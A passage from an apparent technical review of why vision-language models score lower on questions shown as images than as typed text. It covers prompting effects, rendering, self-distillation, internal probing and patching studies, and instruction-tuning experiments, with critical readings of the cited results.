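InternVL3-8B fits the diagnosis much less well. Its GSM8K responses averaged 131 words with text and 142 with images, yet its score was 35 points lower with images. Sun and colleagues note that on MMLU this model often copies out the text in the image before answering, which lengthens the response without adding reasoning, and it may do the same on GSM8K. They write that most models' outputs were 8.6 to 85 times shorter with images. Their tables give lengths for two models on GSM8K, ARC and MMLU, and only one of those six ratios falls in that range (33 times, for Qwen3-VL-8B on GSM8K). The share of the gap that response length can explain is in dispute, since Lau and colleagues asked for step-by-step work in both formats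 and found a gap between responses of similar length.

### Text scores that are too low

Text scores can also fall when a model doesn't write out its working. Pixtral-12B solved 3.79% of GSM8K as text, but 73.24% from images that included the step-by-step sentence. Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved 19.48% as text, although Lau and colleagues got 63.8% from the same model on MATH-500, a much harder test, with a prompt that asked for reasoning. Both models' higher scores on GSM8K images are therefore weak evidence about their vision.

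On MMLU, InternVL3-8B scored 59.83% on text, 71.86% on its own transcriptions and 69.09% on images with a typed instruction. Its text responses averaged just 4.8 words. The example prompts suggest this is because the text version includes the instruction "respond with just the letter", which the image leaves out. The text score therefore probably understates the model's ability.

The image score also depends on whether the instruction, one line about answer format, is typed or placed in the picture. With everything in the picture, InternVL3-8B scored 33.93%, a gap of 25.9 points. With the instruction typed, the gap was −9.3 points. Qwen2.5-VL-32B showed the opposite pattern on GSM8K, scoring 94.92% with everything in the picture and 4.47% with the instruction typed. The problem was in a picture both times, so difficulty reading it can't explain the 90-point difference. For some of these models,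 the placement of the instruction matters more than whether the question is text or pixels.

### Fonts, resolution and real pages

The appearance of the text in the image also affects accuracy. Sun and colleagues compared their standard font with white-on-black text, a monospaced font and a font that imitates handwriting. Changing the font moved accuracy by up to 38 points, and 38 of 60 comparisons with the standard rendering were statistically significant, but only the handwriting font lowered accuracy on average.

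Van Sprang and colleagues found no effect of font, but they measured whether a model gave the same answer across formats, which it can do even when that answer is wrong.

To test whether the models had trouble reading handwriting, the researchers asked Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B to transcribe 50 handwritten questions from each of three benchmarks. The models miscopied only 0.9% to 6.1% of the words, and they were not significantly more likely to answer incorrectly on questions with more copying errors. However, this check mostly covers cases where handwriting did no visible harm. In five of the six samples, accuracy on the handwritten questions was higher than the same model's accuracy on the whole benchmark in the standard font. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, got 48% of the handwritten GSM8K problems right, against 30.71% in the standard font. Samples of 50 are too small to show that handwriting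 helps, but the loss hardly appears in them, so the check can't explain what causes it.

Shrinking the images to as little as half their original size had little effect on most models, but accuracy fell sharply below that. InternVL3.5-8B, which has a component that adjusts to resolution, stayed stable throughout.

The gap reversed on the scientific papers in QASPER. GPT-5.2 scored 51.92% when given a paper as typed text and 77.25% when given images of the PDF pages, with GPT-5 judging the answers. The other four models in the main comparison also scored 10 to 34 points higher from the page images. Sun and colleagues suggest that models were trained on many such documents, whereas plain black text on a white canvas is less familiar.

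When the papers' text was drawn as plain images, without the original layout, GPT-5.2 still scored 70.88%, keeping about three-quarters of the advantage that the original page images had over typed text. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 37.71% on typed papers, 71.36% on plain images and 76.14% on the original pages. InternVL3-8B kept almost none of its advantage. For GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, familiarity with PDFs explains only the smaller part of the difference, and something must be lowering their scores on typed papers.

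The results differed for Wikipedia, where five of six models scored 3.5 to 14 points lower with screenshots than with typed passages. The screenshots sometimes contain a later wording of the article, though, so the inputs match only loosely. When the researchers drew the original SQuAD passages as images and typed the instruction, the seven models scored 5.1 points higher on average than with text. So plain renderings did better than real pages. The SQuAD comparison uses only 100 questions, so it is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that models handle natural documents better than synthetic ones.

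Rendering can also lower accuracy when a question already comes with a diagram. In *SimpleOCR*, Peng, Xia and colleagues (2026) moved the typed question into the picture, below the diagram, in four visual reasoning benchmarks. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 6.9 points lower on average and 12.7 points lower on the worst benchmark. The same model lost only 0.4 points on MMLU in Sun and colleagues' test.

Peng and colleagues then trained the model with GRPO on about 8,500 problems in this format, varying the font, colour and size at random so that it would not learn a single style. In their main comparison, which used typed questions, average accuracy on four visual benchmarks outside the training data was 49.9% before training, 51.2% after ordinary GRPO and 52.6% after GRPO with rendered questions. This comparison does not show how much of the original 6.9-point loss remained.

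### Sorting 5,245 errors

Sun and colleagues coded 5,245 wrong answers to find out what kinds of mistake images cause. GPT-5.2 described a first batch of 1,000 and proposed 415 labels. It then compared further errors with the existing labels until 50 in a row needed no new one. A human annotator approved or rejected every change. A human expert grouped the labels into broad categories, and the team sorted 4,195 errors into them, using up to 150 per model on each benchmark.

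Calculation errors made up 11.1% of mistakes on text and 16.7% on images, while the share of format errors rose from 5.9% to 8.0%. The shares of factual and reasoning errors barely changed. The researchers conclude that images leave a model's knowledge and logic intact but lead it to write out less of the working that would catch careless errors.

The coding only weakly supports that conclusion. The percentages are shares of errors, and the number of errors also changes. Qwen3-VL-8B got about 6% of GSM8K wrong from text and 69% wrong from images, so a category with the same share of errors in both would contain almost eleven times as many errors from images. The rise in calculation errors was also no longer significant when Sun and colleagues compared text and image errors within the same model and benchmark, which suggests that the pooled figures partly reflect a different mix of benchmarks.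 Only the format, incomplete and miscellaneous categories still differed significantly.

The labels are uncertain too. In a check on 50 errors, GPT-5.2 and the human annotators agreed 75% of the time ($\kappa = 0.57$, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Factual and reasoning errors were the hardest to tell apart, and the central claim depends on those two categories. Short answers make labelling harder, because a bare "12" gives an annotator almost no way to tell an arithmetic slip from a misunderstanding of the problem. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for the cause is correlational or comes from interventions that don't separate the possible mechanisms. The step-by-step sentence is still much better evidence than the error labels.

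### Training on the model's own text answers

If a model reasons well from text and barely reasons from images, its text answers can serve as training data for images. This is self-distillation, and Sun and colleagues carried it out in four steps:

1. The model answers the typed problems in a benchmark's training set.
2. The researchers keep the responses that end in the correct answer.
3. They draw each of those problems as an image and pair it with the response the model wrote from text.
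4. They fine-tune the model to produce that response when it sees the image.

For the baker's picture, the training target would be the working that the model wrote for the typed question. If $q$ is the typed problem, $v$ its image and $y$ a correct response that the original model $\pi_0$ wrote from $q$, the loss is the usual one for supervised training:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid v, y_{<t}), \qquad y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid q)$$

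This is instruction tuning rather than preference optimisation because there are no rejected responses. It does not use the answers the model would have given to the image, whereas one method in *Same Semantics, Different Paths* (2026) trains the model at each token of its own image-based answers.

Training took only about two hours on one H100 chip for two passes over roughly 7,000 GSM8K examples. The researchers used LoRA, which adds a small number of trainable weights to a model and leaves the original ones fixed, and they applied it only to the language backbone.

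Self-distillation raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on GSM8K images from 30.71% to 92.72%, and its text accuracy from 93.56% to 94.09%. The gap shrank from 62.85 to 1.37 points, with a gap-closure share of 99%. The average image response grew from 4 words to 110. The narrowing is real, since the inputs were matched and all four scores are reported, but much of it needed no training. The step-by-step sentence alone had raised image accuracy to 86.96%. Self-distillation added about 6 points to that, and users no longer have to add the sentence to their prompts.

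InternVL3-8B also improved, from 78.01% on the text version of GSM8K and 42.53% on the image version to about 90% on both. Its image responses stayed about the same length (142 words before training, 147 after), so training must have improved their content.

The gains partly carried over to other tests. After training on MMLU, which is mostly not mathematics, Qwen3-VL-8B reached about 85% on GSM8K images, and its GSM8K gap fell to 8.57 points. After training on GSM8K, InternVL3-8B's accuracy on MMLU images rose from 33.93% to 68.00%. Training may also have helped with ordinary visual questions. InternVL3-8B trained on MMLU rose from 46.94% to 53.87% on the standard format of MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions with pictures, although Sun and colleagues describe the overall MMMU-Pro results as largely stable.

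All of these figures come from single training runs. The self-distillation images used one plain style, so the results don't show whether the gains would hold in other fonts.

### A gap that closed because text accuracy fell

On MMLU, the same method gave very different results for the two models:

| Model and training set | MMLU text | MMLU images | Gap in points | Gap-closure share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
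| Qwen3-VL-8B, GSM8K | 78.44% → 75.49% | 71.01% → 72.70% | 7.43 → 2.79 | 23% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, MMLU | 78.44% → 72.20% | 71.01% → 71.73% | 7.43 → 0.47 | 10% |
| InternVL3-8B, GSM8K | 59.83% → 75.16% | 33.93% → 68.00% | 25.90 → 7.16 | 132% |
| InternVL3-8B, MMLU | 59.83% → 73.99% | 33.93% → 72.45% | 25.90 → 1.54 | 149% |

Judged by the gap alone, Qwen3-VL-8B trained on MMLU is the best result in the table, with less than half a point remaining. But the gap shrank by 6.96 points, and that figure splits into two parts:

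$$\underbrace{(78.44 - 72.20)}_{\text{text accuracy lost}} + \underbrace{(71.73 - 71.01)}_{\text{image accuracy gained}} = 6.24 + 0.72 = 6.96$$

Lost text accuracy accounts for 90% of the narrowing of the gap. Of MMLU's 14,042 questions, the model got about 100 more right as images after training and about 880 fewer right as text. The training would bring almost no benefit to a user who sends only images and would leave one who types questions clearly worse off. Sun and colleagues write that every model kept or improved its text accuracy, but it fell in both Qwen3-VL-8B rows in this table.

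The same run is evidence against the idea that short answers cause the gap. Qwen3-VL-8B's responses to MMLU images grew from an average of 8 words to 258, but accuracy rose by less than a point. Longer responses can help with grade-school arithmetic, which has steps to write out, but many MMLU questions depend on knowing a fact, which more writing won't supply. Why text accuracy fell is less clear. The text responses also grew, from 39 words to 262, and one guess is that some may have reached the 1,024-token limit before giving an answer.

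InternVL3-8B's gains on MMLU are much larger, though its shares exceed 100% partly because the original text score was too low. Its text responses grew from 5 words to more than 100 in both runs, and text accuracy rose by 14 to 15 points even though the training inputs were all images. The model evidently learned, in part, to write out its reasoning whatever the input format. A run with the same responses but with the problems given as text, like the plain-text control that Hua and colleagues used for TokenSwap, would show how much of the gain depended on the images.

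### Which part of the model to train

Sun and colleagues repeated the GSM8K training of Qwen3-VL-8B with different parts of the model fixed:

| Parts trained | Responses used | Text | Images | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language backbone | Correct only | 94.09% | 92.72% | 1.37 |
| Encoder and backbone | Correct only | 93.30% | 92.57% | 0.73 |
| Encoder and backbone | All | 93.71% | 91.28% | 2.43 |
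| Vision encoder | Correct only | 93.25% | 85.29% | 7.96 |

Training the backbone alone was enough, because training the encoder as well changed image accuracy by less than the margin of error, which is about 1.4 points on a test of 1,319 problems. Keeping the wrong responses lowered accuracy by only 1.29 points, which suggests that the method could work without an answer key. But Qwen3-VL-8B solves about 94% of such problems from text, so there were probably few wrong responses to remove, and keeping them might lower a weaker model's accuracy more.

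The researchers take these results as a sign that adapting the backbone is the key. Training the backbone is more effective, but training only the vision encoder also raised image accuracy by almost 55 points, with the backbone unchanged. Changing either part can make the model reason from images, so improving the model by training one part doesn't show that this part caused the problem.

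## Where the loss occurs inside the network

When a model answers a typed question correctly but gets the same question wrong as a picture, the visual tokens may lack information it needs, or the language backbone may receive that information and fail to use it. The self-distillation results don't show which, because training either part narrowed the gap. Other researchers have examined the models' internals using probes and patching. A probe is a small separate model that predicts a fact, such as the number of objects in a picture, from the network's internal vectors. Patching replaces some of those vectors during a run to see whether the answer changes.

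### Different components for the same task

In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) built text and image versions of five tasks and tested three models on them. The last three columns show the modality gap in points.

| Task | Text version | Image version | Qwen2-VL-7B | Pixtral-12B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | List of objects | Picture of the objects | 8.4 | −16.8 | 15.9 |
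| Arithmetic | Typed sum | The same sum drawn in black on white | 31.6 | 3.0 | 11.5 |
| Colour order | Sentence naming four colours in a row | Scene with four coloured objects | 12.6 | −3.2 | 30.1 |
| Factual recall | Name of a person or landmark | Photograph | 5.4 | 38.4 | 14.2 |
| Sentiment | Short description of a scene | Picture of the scene | 4.8 | 28.6 | 6.1 |

The text and image versions match most closely for arithmetic. For the other tasks, the two versions share the task more than the individual questions. For factual recall, Qwen2-VL-7B received 416 names but 1,265 photographs, and it also had to recognise who or what each photograph showed. All the questions ask for a one-word or one-number answer in both formats, so missing written reasoning, which accounted for most of Qwen3-VL-8B's gap on GSM8K, can't explain these gaps.

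The researchers then looked for the circuit behind each version, meaning the smallest set of components that does the task nearly as well as the whole model. A component is one neuron, or one attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in the input). The search has four steps:

1. Pair each question with another that has a different answer, for instance "56 + 14" with a different sum.
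2. Estimate how much the model's answer would shift if a given component took its value from the second question. Gradients provide this estimate for all components at once.
3. Rank the components and keep the top few per cent.
4. Give every other component its value from the second question, and measure how strongly the model still favours the right answer.

The score in the last step is called faithfulness. If $D$ is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the other question's answer, then

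$$F = \frac{D_{\text{circuit}} - D_{\text{none}}}{D_{\text{full}} - D_{\text{none}}}$$

where "none" means that every component has its value from the second question. The researchers took the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 80%, and measured it on questions that they hadn't used in the search.

Text circuits contained 7% of the components on average, and image circuits 15%. The two circuits shared almost nothing in the part that processes the data (the picture or its text counterpart). They overlapped by 12% in the part that processes the question and by 38% at the final position, where the model produces the answer. Yet faithfulness barely fell when Nikankin and colleagues swapped the question or answer parts between the two circuits, whereas swapping the data parts made the circuits perform no better than with random components.

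They conclude that the processing of the data is the leading cause of the gap, but the exchanges are not enough evidence for that. Pixtral counted better from pictures than from text even though its circuits were also separate, so separate circuits don't by themselves make a model worse at images. The exchange of data parts was also the least exact, because words don't correspond one-to-one with patches of the picture.

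### Moving late vectors to earlier layers

Nikankin and colleagues next tested the data processing more directly. As visual tokens pass through the backbone's layers, their vectors grow more similar to those of the matching text. But by the time they are most similar, attention has already moved much of the picture's information to the question and answer positions. The researchers reasoned that text-like vectors would help if they were available earlier.

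Their method, back-patching, runs the model twice on the same picture and needs no training. In the first run, they save the vectors at all the visual tokens from a later layer, or from a few neighbouring layers. In the second, they insert those vectors at an earlier layer and let the model continue from there.

Accuracy on images rose by an average of 4.6 points, equal to about 32% of the gap, but the gains varied widely. Pixtral gained 17.8 points on sentiment, about a quarter of the total gain across all fifteen combinations of model and task. It also gained 4.0 points on colour order, where it had no gap.

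The 32% figure may be too high an estimate of the harm done by late alignment, for two reasons. First, the researchers report the best of several hundred layer settings for each model and task, which inflates the gain unless it is confirmed on new questions. Second, back-patching gives the image extra processing, which might help regardless of what the vectors resemble. To check this, the researchers back-patched the text versions and found smaller gains in about 79% of cases. But Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemma-3-12B already scored about 99% on typed arithmetic, so extra processing could barely raise their scores on that task.

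Factual recall gained least, between 0.3 and 2.4 points. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues describe this task as two steps, where the model forms a representation of the person or landmark and then retrieves facts about it. If the first step finishes late, back-patching should help, but it mostly doesn't. This may be because the model identifies the person at the question's positions, which back-patching doesn't change. Nikankin and colleagues suggest a similar explanation.

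### Reading the encoder directly

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) tested four vision encoders on six visual tasks, then tested full models built on the same encoders. Training on images had changed only the connecting module in these models, so the encoder was identical in both tests. The tasks have no text versions, so the difference between the two scores is not a modality gap, but it does bear on whether the encoder's output contained the information the full model needed.

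For the matching tasks, the read-out compares the encoder's vector at a marked point in one image with its vectors at four candidate points in another, and chooses the point whose vector is most similar. The table gives the results for DINOv2, which was trained on images alone, and SigLIP, which was trained on images and captions.

| Task | DINOv2 read-out | DINOv2 full model | SigLIP read-out | SigLIP full model | SigLIP full model, blank image |
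|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same point in two photographs of a scene | 81.9% | 17.0% | 63.2% | 24.6% | 24.0% |
| Same part on two different objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 39.1% | 30.4% | 31.5% |
| Parts with the same function | 41.1% | 15.5% | 24.8% | 14.7% | 16.0% |
| Which of two objects is nearer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 84.0% | 66.3% | 61.2% |
| Which painting shares a style | 67.5% | 53.0% | 74.4% | 42.7% | 42.8% |
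| Odd one out among 3D objects | 59.8% | 31.5% | 58.7% | 32.0% | 30.7% |

The full models did far worse than their encoders, and often no better than they did with a blank image. Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose encoders were trained together with the rest of the model, mostly showed the same pattern.

Fu and colleagues then looked for where the failure occurs. The same kind of read-out generally still worked after the connecting module and through most of the backbone, though for some tasks its accuracy dropped sharply in the last layer. Adding trainable vectors to the prompt helped only slightly. On most tasks, fine-tuning the backbone on 5,000 examples of the task raised accuracy more than fine-tuning the same number of weights in the encoder or connecting module. They conclude that the backbone fails to use the visual information available to it and relies instead on its language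 prior, the answer it would favour without the image. They add that current encoders aren't necessarily good enough for every task.

The comparison puts the full model at a greater disadvantage than it appears to, because the read-out receives the exact positions of the points, whereas the model has to find the labels "A" to "D" in the picture. Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, measured how much this matters by asking Qwen3-VL-8B to match identical squiggles across two images. The model got 41% right and a read-out with the positions got 100%, but the shapes were exact copies, so the read-out was just detecting identical pixels. A probe limited to the position from which the model answers got 64%, which reduces the gap from 59 to 23 percentage points.

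In matching the same part on two different objects, that probe did no better than the model (43.3% against 43.8%). Read-outs at the marked points did better, so the information was in the visual tokens but didn't reach the answer. Zhang then trained only the few attention heads that compare the two images, which make up 0.02% of the model's weights, and accuracy rose by 25 to 28 points.

Results on a 3D counting task show how much training on the task can matter. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) introduces *BedBench*, in which a model must count the blocks of each colour in an object shown from two sides. Qwen3.5-27B got every count right for 3.0% of objects, while a probe on the backbone's input did so for 65.0%. The researchers take this as a sign that the backbone has difficulty using what it receives. But the probe had trained on 800 such objects, and the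 model had trained on none of them. After the researchers fine-tuned the backbone on the same 800 objects, it got every count right for 68.6%. So the visual tokens contained the counts, and the backbone needed only a small amount of training data to learn to extract them.

*Look at Where You Think* (2026) tested the visual tokens without a probe. The researchers encoded the whole image, then gave Qwen3.5-4B only the tokens from the region relevant to the question. Accuracy rose by 4.5 points on TreeBench, which tests relations between several objects, and fell by 6.3 points on V\*, another visual benchmark. The model could answer most of the questions with a fraction of its usual tokens, so on TreeBench at least, part of its difficulty was selecting the right ones.

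### Recognising facts and reasoning from them

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Compose and Fuse*, argue that the main barrier is integration rather than perception. They gave four open models small logic puzzles. Each puzzle combined a typed rule, such as "curious people are purple", with a fact, such as "Bob is curious", given as text, a simple diagram or speech. The model then chose among four conclusions.

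When one fact decided the answer and the rest were distractors, the models averaged 94.5% accuracy with all the facts as text and 65.3% with all of them as diagrams, a gap of 29.2 points. When the conclusion required three facts, accuracy was 94.6% with all three as text and 73.2% with all three as diagrams, but only 52.0% when text, diagram and speech each supplied one. If weak vision were the only problem, accuracy with mixed formats should have fallen between the text-only and diagram-only results.

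The researchers next asked three of the models only to identify the facts, which they did almost perfectly. When a two-step prompt had the models list all the facts and then reason from the list, accuracy improved substantially in all three. As with the similar two-pass transcription that closed Qwen3-VL-8B's gap on GSM8K, the cause is ambiguous, because the prompt separates recognition from reasoning but also turns the pictured facts into words. Either change could explain the improvement.

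In a further test, Wang and colleagues spread Qwen2.5-Omni's attention more evenly in the first four layers of the backbone, and accuracy improved. The same change in middle or late layers had little effect. This supports their view that these models combine sources badly in the early layers.

Their broader claim that perception isn't the barrier depends heavily on the choice of pictures. The researchers wanted to keep perception easy, so the diagrams contain little more than a name, an attribute and a line between them. The puzzles show that a large gap can exist when recognition is nearly perfect, but not how often recognition is the problem with photographs, where TokenSwap's models lost far more than they did with drawn words.

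### What probes and patches can prove

A successful probe proves that the information is present in a form the probe can extract, but not that the model uses it. When Zhang removed the part of Qwen3-VL-8B's internal vector that the squiggle probe relied on, or amplified it up to fourfold, accuracy moved by at most 0.2 points. The model was evidently getting its answers by another route, and the signal the probe had found had no influence on them at that point in the network.

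A failed probe proves even less, because the encoder may hold information that the probe can't recover. In the *BedBench* study, simple probes on averaged vectors, trained on 100 objects, recovered the full counts for at most 3.5% of objects. A probe that could attend to individual patches, trained on 800 objects, recovered 61.7% from Qwen3.5-27B's encoder.

Patching gives better evidence about causes because researchers change the model and observe the result. When Zhang scrambled the attention of the heads that compare images, accuracy fell by 15 to 32 percentage points on exact copies and on points from the same scene. Scrambling other heads lowered it by at most 7, so the model does use the image-comparing heads for the task. But an intervention that raises accuracy shows only that a change at that place can help. The original fault may be elsewhere, just as a prompt to think step by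 step can help a model without changing its weights.

Negative results depend on where researchers patch. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) used pictures that contradict expectations, such as a blue banana. Patching the last token did not change the answers, but patching the whole sequence did, because the visual information was spread over many tokens. Patched vectors may also be unlike anything the model normally processes. Nikankin and colleagues give this explanation for why accuracy fell after the first round, in all but one combination of model and task, when they repeated back-patching on the same picture.

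Probes are more persuasive when they track a failure across layers. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined cases where a Qwen model was shown a picture with an unexpected number of parts and gave the familiar number instead. In 49.8% of these errors by the 3B model and 62.5% by the 7B model, a probe found the correct count partway through the backbone, before the familiar one replaced it. In the rest, the probe found no such clear signal, and the model may never have had the correct count.

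### Detail the encoder discards

Charts are a good test of the encoder because the answer can depend on the exact height of a line. *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) first tested whether CLIP could choose the right caption for a chart. On FigureQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, CLIP scored 48.6%, no better than guessing. A 13B model with the same CLIP encoder, kept frozen, reached 78.4% after training on charts, so CLIP's vectors already contained much of the information needed to answer. Many researchers would have read the first score as a sign that this information was lost.

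The researchers then trained CLIP on about eight million examples, mostly charts, with wrong captions that closely resembled the right ones. A model with this encoder reached 86.2% on FigureQA. Across all the benchmarks, chart training raised the 13B model's average from 25.9% to 53.2% with the original encoder, and the better encoder raised it to 56.0%. A smaller model gained more from the better encoder, improving from 49.4% to 54.1%. The encoder therefore limits these models, but much less than their lack of chart training did. The gain from the new encoder may not come from recovering lost detail, since the encoder could be presenting the same information in a form that is easier to learn from.

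*LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) tested what a backbone can repair by stopping patches from exchanging information in the last 6, 12, 18 or all 24 layers of an encoder. The backbone could rebuild the high-level features that the last layers normally add, such as what an object is, but it couldn't make up for the loss of earlier processing, which extracts basic visual features.

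The clearest evidence of lost detail in a current model comes from *ResVision* (2026), which examined the encoder of Qwen3.8. Each visual token covers 32 by 32 pixels. A linear probe used to reconstruct striped patterns from the tokens recovered less than half of the variation once the stripes repeated more often than about every 42 pixels. *ResVision* also compared a fine pattern with a copy whose light and dark stripes were swapped. The vectors for the two patterns were 1.42 apart after the encoder's first step, on a scale where 0 means the same direction and 2 the opposite, but only 0.07 apart in the final tokens. The backbone therefore receives nearly the same token for both patterns and has little chance of telling them apart.

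Even here, the encoder is only part of the problem. The researchers drew between 6 and 20 small shapes in a strip covered by ten visual tokens. When there were more shapes than tokens, the model never counted them correctly, yet a linear probe recovered the right number from the tokens every time. The probe had only seven possible counts to choose from and may have detected how crowded the strip was, which is easier than counting. Still, the tokens held enough information to distinguish 12 shapes from 15, which the model failed to do.

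Enlarging a picture before encoding it adds no information, but it spreads each detail over more tokens. Qwen3.8 counted three stripes on a shoe in one photograph at its original size, but correctly counted four when the whole picture was four times larger. A method that chooses how much to enlarge each picture raised the average accuracy of four recent models across 29 benchmarks by 0.7 to 2.7 points. Those gains can't be credited to the encoder alone, because extra tokens also make crowded objects easier for the backbone to count.

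## Instruction tuning: teaching visual tasks through their text versions

Even when the visual tokens contain the information a model needs, the backbone has to learn to use them. Developers teach much of this through instruction tuning. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, which set the pattern for many later models. LLaVA connects CLIP's vision encoder to Vicuna, an open language model, through a single trainable matrix. The researchers first trained only that matrix, on 595,000 captioned images, and then trained it together with Vicuna on 158,000 requests and answers. They kept the encoder fixed throughout.

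A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote those answers without access to the images. It used captions and the coordinates of the main objects to write conversations, descriptions and reasoning questions about each scene. LLaVA therefore learned to produce from an image what GPT-4 had produced from a text version of it. Sun and colleagues' self-distillation uses the same approach, with the model as its own teacher. But captions and coordinates leave out many details, such as the small print on a label, so the training answers could teach LLaVA little about them.

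### Short answers and text-rich images

Most later training sets relied on visual questions with answers of a few words, because a person can write "14" much faster than they can list fourteen bars in a chart. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested whether such answers also teach a model to reason in *Improve Vision Language Model Chain-of-thought Reasoning* (2024). They trained a LLaVA model on 193,000 short answers. Its average accuracy over eight visual benchmarks rose from 65.5% to 71.1% when it answered directly, but only from 62.7% to 65.6% when it had to reason first. On MathVista, a set of mathematics questions with pictures, accuracy with reasoning fell from 40.3% to 38.6%. Training on worked answers written by GPT-4o instead raised the average with reasoning to 73.2%.

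Text-rich images, such as scanned documents, may not help much either, because a model can often answer by finding and copying a phrase. The short-answer training taught the model to read scanned documents but not to reason from them. It scored 78.0% on questions about these documents when it answered directly and 68.8% when it reasoned first.

Adding up to 100,000 text-only mathematics examples raised MathVista accuracy with reasoning by at most 1.4 points, whereas adding chart questions with images raised it by 5.5 points. None of these benchmarks has a matched text version, so the study doesn't measure the modality gap. Its results do suggest that text-only training transfers only weakly to image tasks when nothing in the training connects text and images.

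### Three tasks with easy and hard versions

In *Generalizing from SIMPLE to HARD Visual Reasoning*, Park, Panigrahi and colleagues (2025) built that connection into the training data. They generated three kinds of puzzle, each as an image and as text, and tested whether a model trained on easy image puzzles could solve hard ones.

| Task | What the model does | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
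| Table Readout | Reads the numbers along a highlighted path through a table | Up to 4 straight segments, 12 cells on average | More than 4 segments, 35 cells on average |
| Grid Navigation | Finds a route that collects every object and avoids obstacles | 1–2 objects, one kind of obstacle | 2–5 objects, 3–5 kinds of obstacle |
| Visual Analogy | Works out a rule from two rows of shapes and applies it to a third | The rule concerns the same attribute in every row, such as colour | The attribute changes from row to row, in combinations absent from training |

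For tables and grids, the text version is LaTeX code, which specifies the contents of every cell. The text version of Visual Analogy matches the image less closely, because it lists the shapes, colours and sizes in each panel without saying which shape has which colour.

A simpler fourth task, reading consecutive numbers row by row, shows the problem Park and colleagues wanted to solve. They trained Eagle, an 8B model, on 80,000 easy examples with 5 to 10 numbers each, then tested it on tables with 25 to 30. It scored 80% when trained and tested on text, and 20% when trained and tested on images. They treat the 60-point difference as a measure of the modality gap, but the two scores come from separately trained models.

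They compared several training mixtures. Every training answer includes written reasoning, and no mixture includes a hard image.

- Text: easy problems as text.
- Image: easy problems as images.
- Image-via-Text: easy problems as images, where the model must first write out the text version and then reason from it.
- Mix: equal parts of the three above.
- Mix+: half Mix, half hard problems as text.
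- Align-Mix+: a short first phase of Text and Image-via-Text, then Mix+.

On the row-by-row task, Mix raised accuracy on images of medium-length tables almost to the level of text training. A difference remained on the longest tables, but it disappeared when the researchers first trained the backbone on 10,000 easy text examples.

They also tested Mix on an easier variant of Visual Analogy and reported one model's scores in both formats. After 120,000 examples, the model scored 49.0% on hard text and 41.0% on hard images, a gap of 8 points. A run with 240,000 examples had a gap of 0.2 points, but only because text accuracy was lower, at 39.8%, while image accuracy was also slightly lower, at 39.6%.

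### Learning the hard version from text

Easy examples weren't enough for the three main tasks. Whether Eagle trained on Text, Image or Mix, it solved no more than 25% of the hard problems in either format. Adding hard problems as text changed the results on hard images, both for Eagle (with 120,000 examples) and for Qwen2.5-VL-7B (with 60,000):

| Task | Model | Image | Mix | Mix+ | Align-Mix+ |
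|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table Readout | Eagle | 25% or less | 25% or less | 64% | 76% |
| Table Readout | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17% | 17% | 66% | 92% |
| Grid Navigation | Eagle | 25% or less | 25% or less | 92% | 96% |
| Grid Navigation | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29% | 12% | 85% | 58% |
| Visual Analogy | Eagle | 25% or less | 25% or less | 35% | 56% |
| Visual Analogy | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0% | 0% | 17% | 34% |

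The models had trained only on easy images, but they learned a harder skill from text and applied it to images. The transfer was far from complete. With Mix+, Eagle reached at least 95% on the hard text versions, but its accuracy on the image versions was still about 30 points lower for Table Readout and 60 points lower for Visual Analogy. The extra phase in Align-Mix+ usually helped, but it lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on Grid Navigation by 27 points.

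Practice in converting images to text was the most important part of the training. When the researchers replaced the Mix half of Mix+ with Image-via-Text alone, Eagle's accuracy on Table Readout and Visual Analogy rose by a further 20 to 30 points. But the model then wrote out the whole table before reasoning, which made its responses on the row-by-row task about three times as long.

Models trained with Mix+ skip this step by default. Park and colleagues' conclusion that the conversion has become internal is only partly true. When the researchers started Eagle's response with the word "Convert", the model wrote out the table first, and its accuracy on hard Table Readout images rose from 73.2% to 96.6%. Even after Align-Mix+, the same prompt raised accuracy from 87.6% to 98.0%. In Visual Analogy, a model with extra text training at the start did slightly worse with the prompt (70.2% against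 73.6%), so explicit conversion no longer helped there.

The transfer also depended on written reasoning. When the researchers removed it from the Mix+ stage, accuracy on hard Visual Analogy images fell to between 0% and 3.6%. One of these models had already learned to solve 97.8% of the hard text puzzles without writing out its steps, yet it solved none of the image puzzles.

It is less clear how detailed the reasoning should be. Eagle read tables much better when each step also named the row and column. But *Revisiting the Necessity of Lengthy Chain-of-Thought in Vision-centric Reasoning Generalization* (2025), a study of mazes, found that a sparse list of coordinates generalised best to other maze sizes. That study added reinforcement learning after the supervised stage, which may have taught the model steps that the short examples left out.

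### How far the puzzles generalise

Park and colleagues' appendix gives several reasons for caution about the size of these effects. On the row-by-row task, image-trained accuracy on medium-length tables ranged from 30% to 70% depending on the colour used to highlight cells. The tables also spell out their digits ("NINE" instead of 9) because the model confused 7 with 9 and 0 with 8. For some tasks, a better reasoning format may be all that a model needs. In an early version of Grid Navigation, a more detailed format led to almost perfect results on hard images with every mixture, so the researchers made the task harder in order to compare the mixtures.

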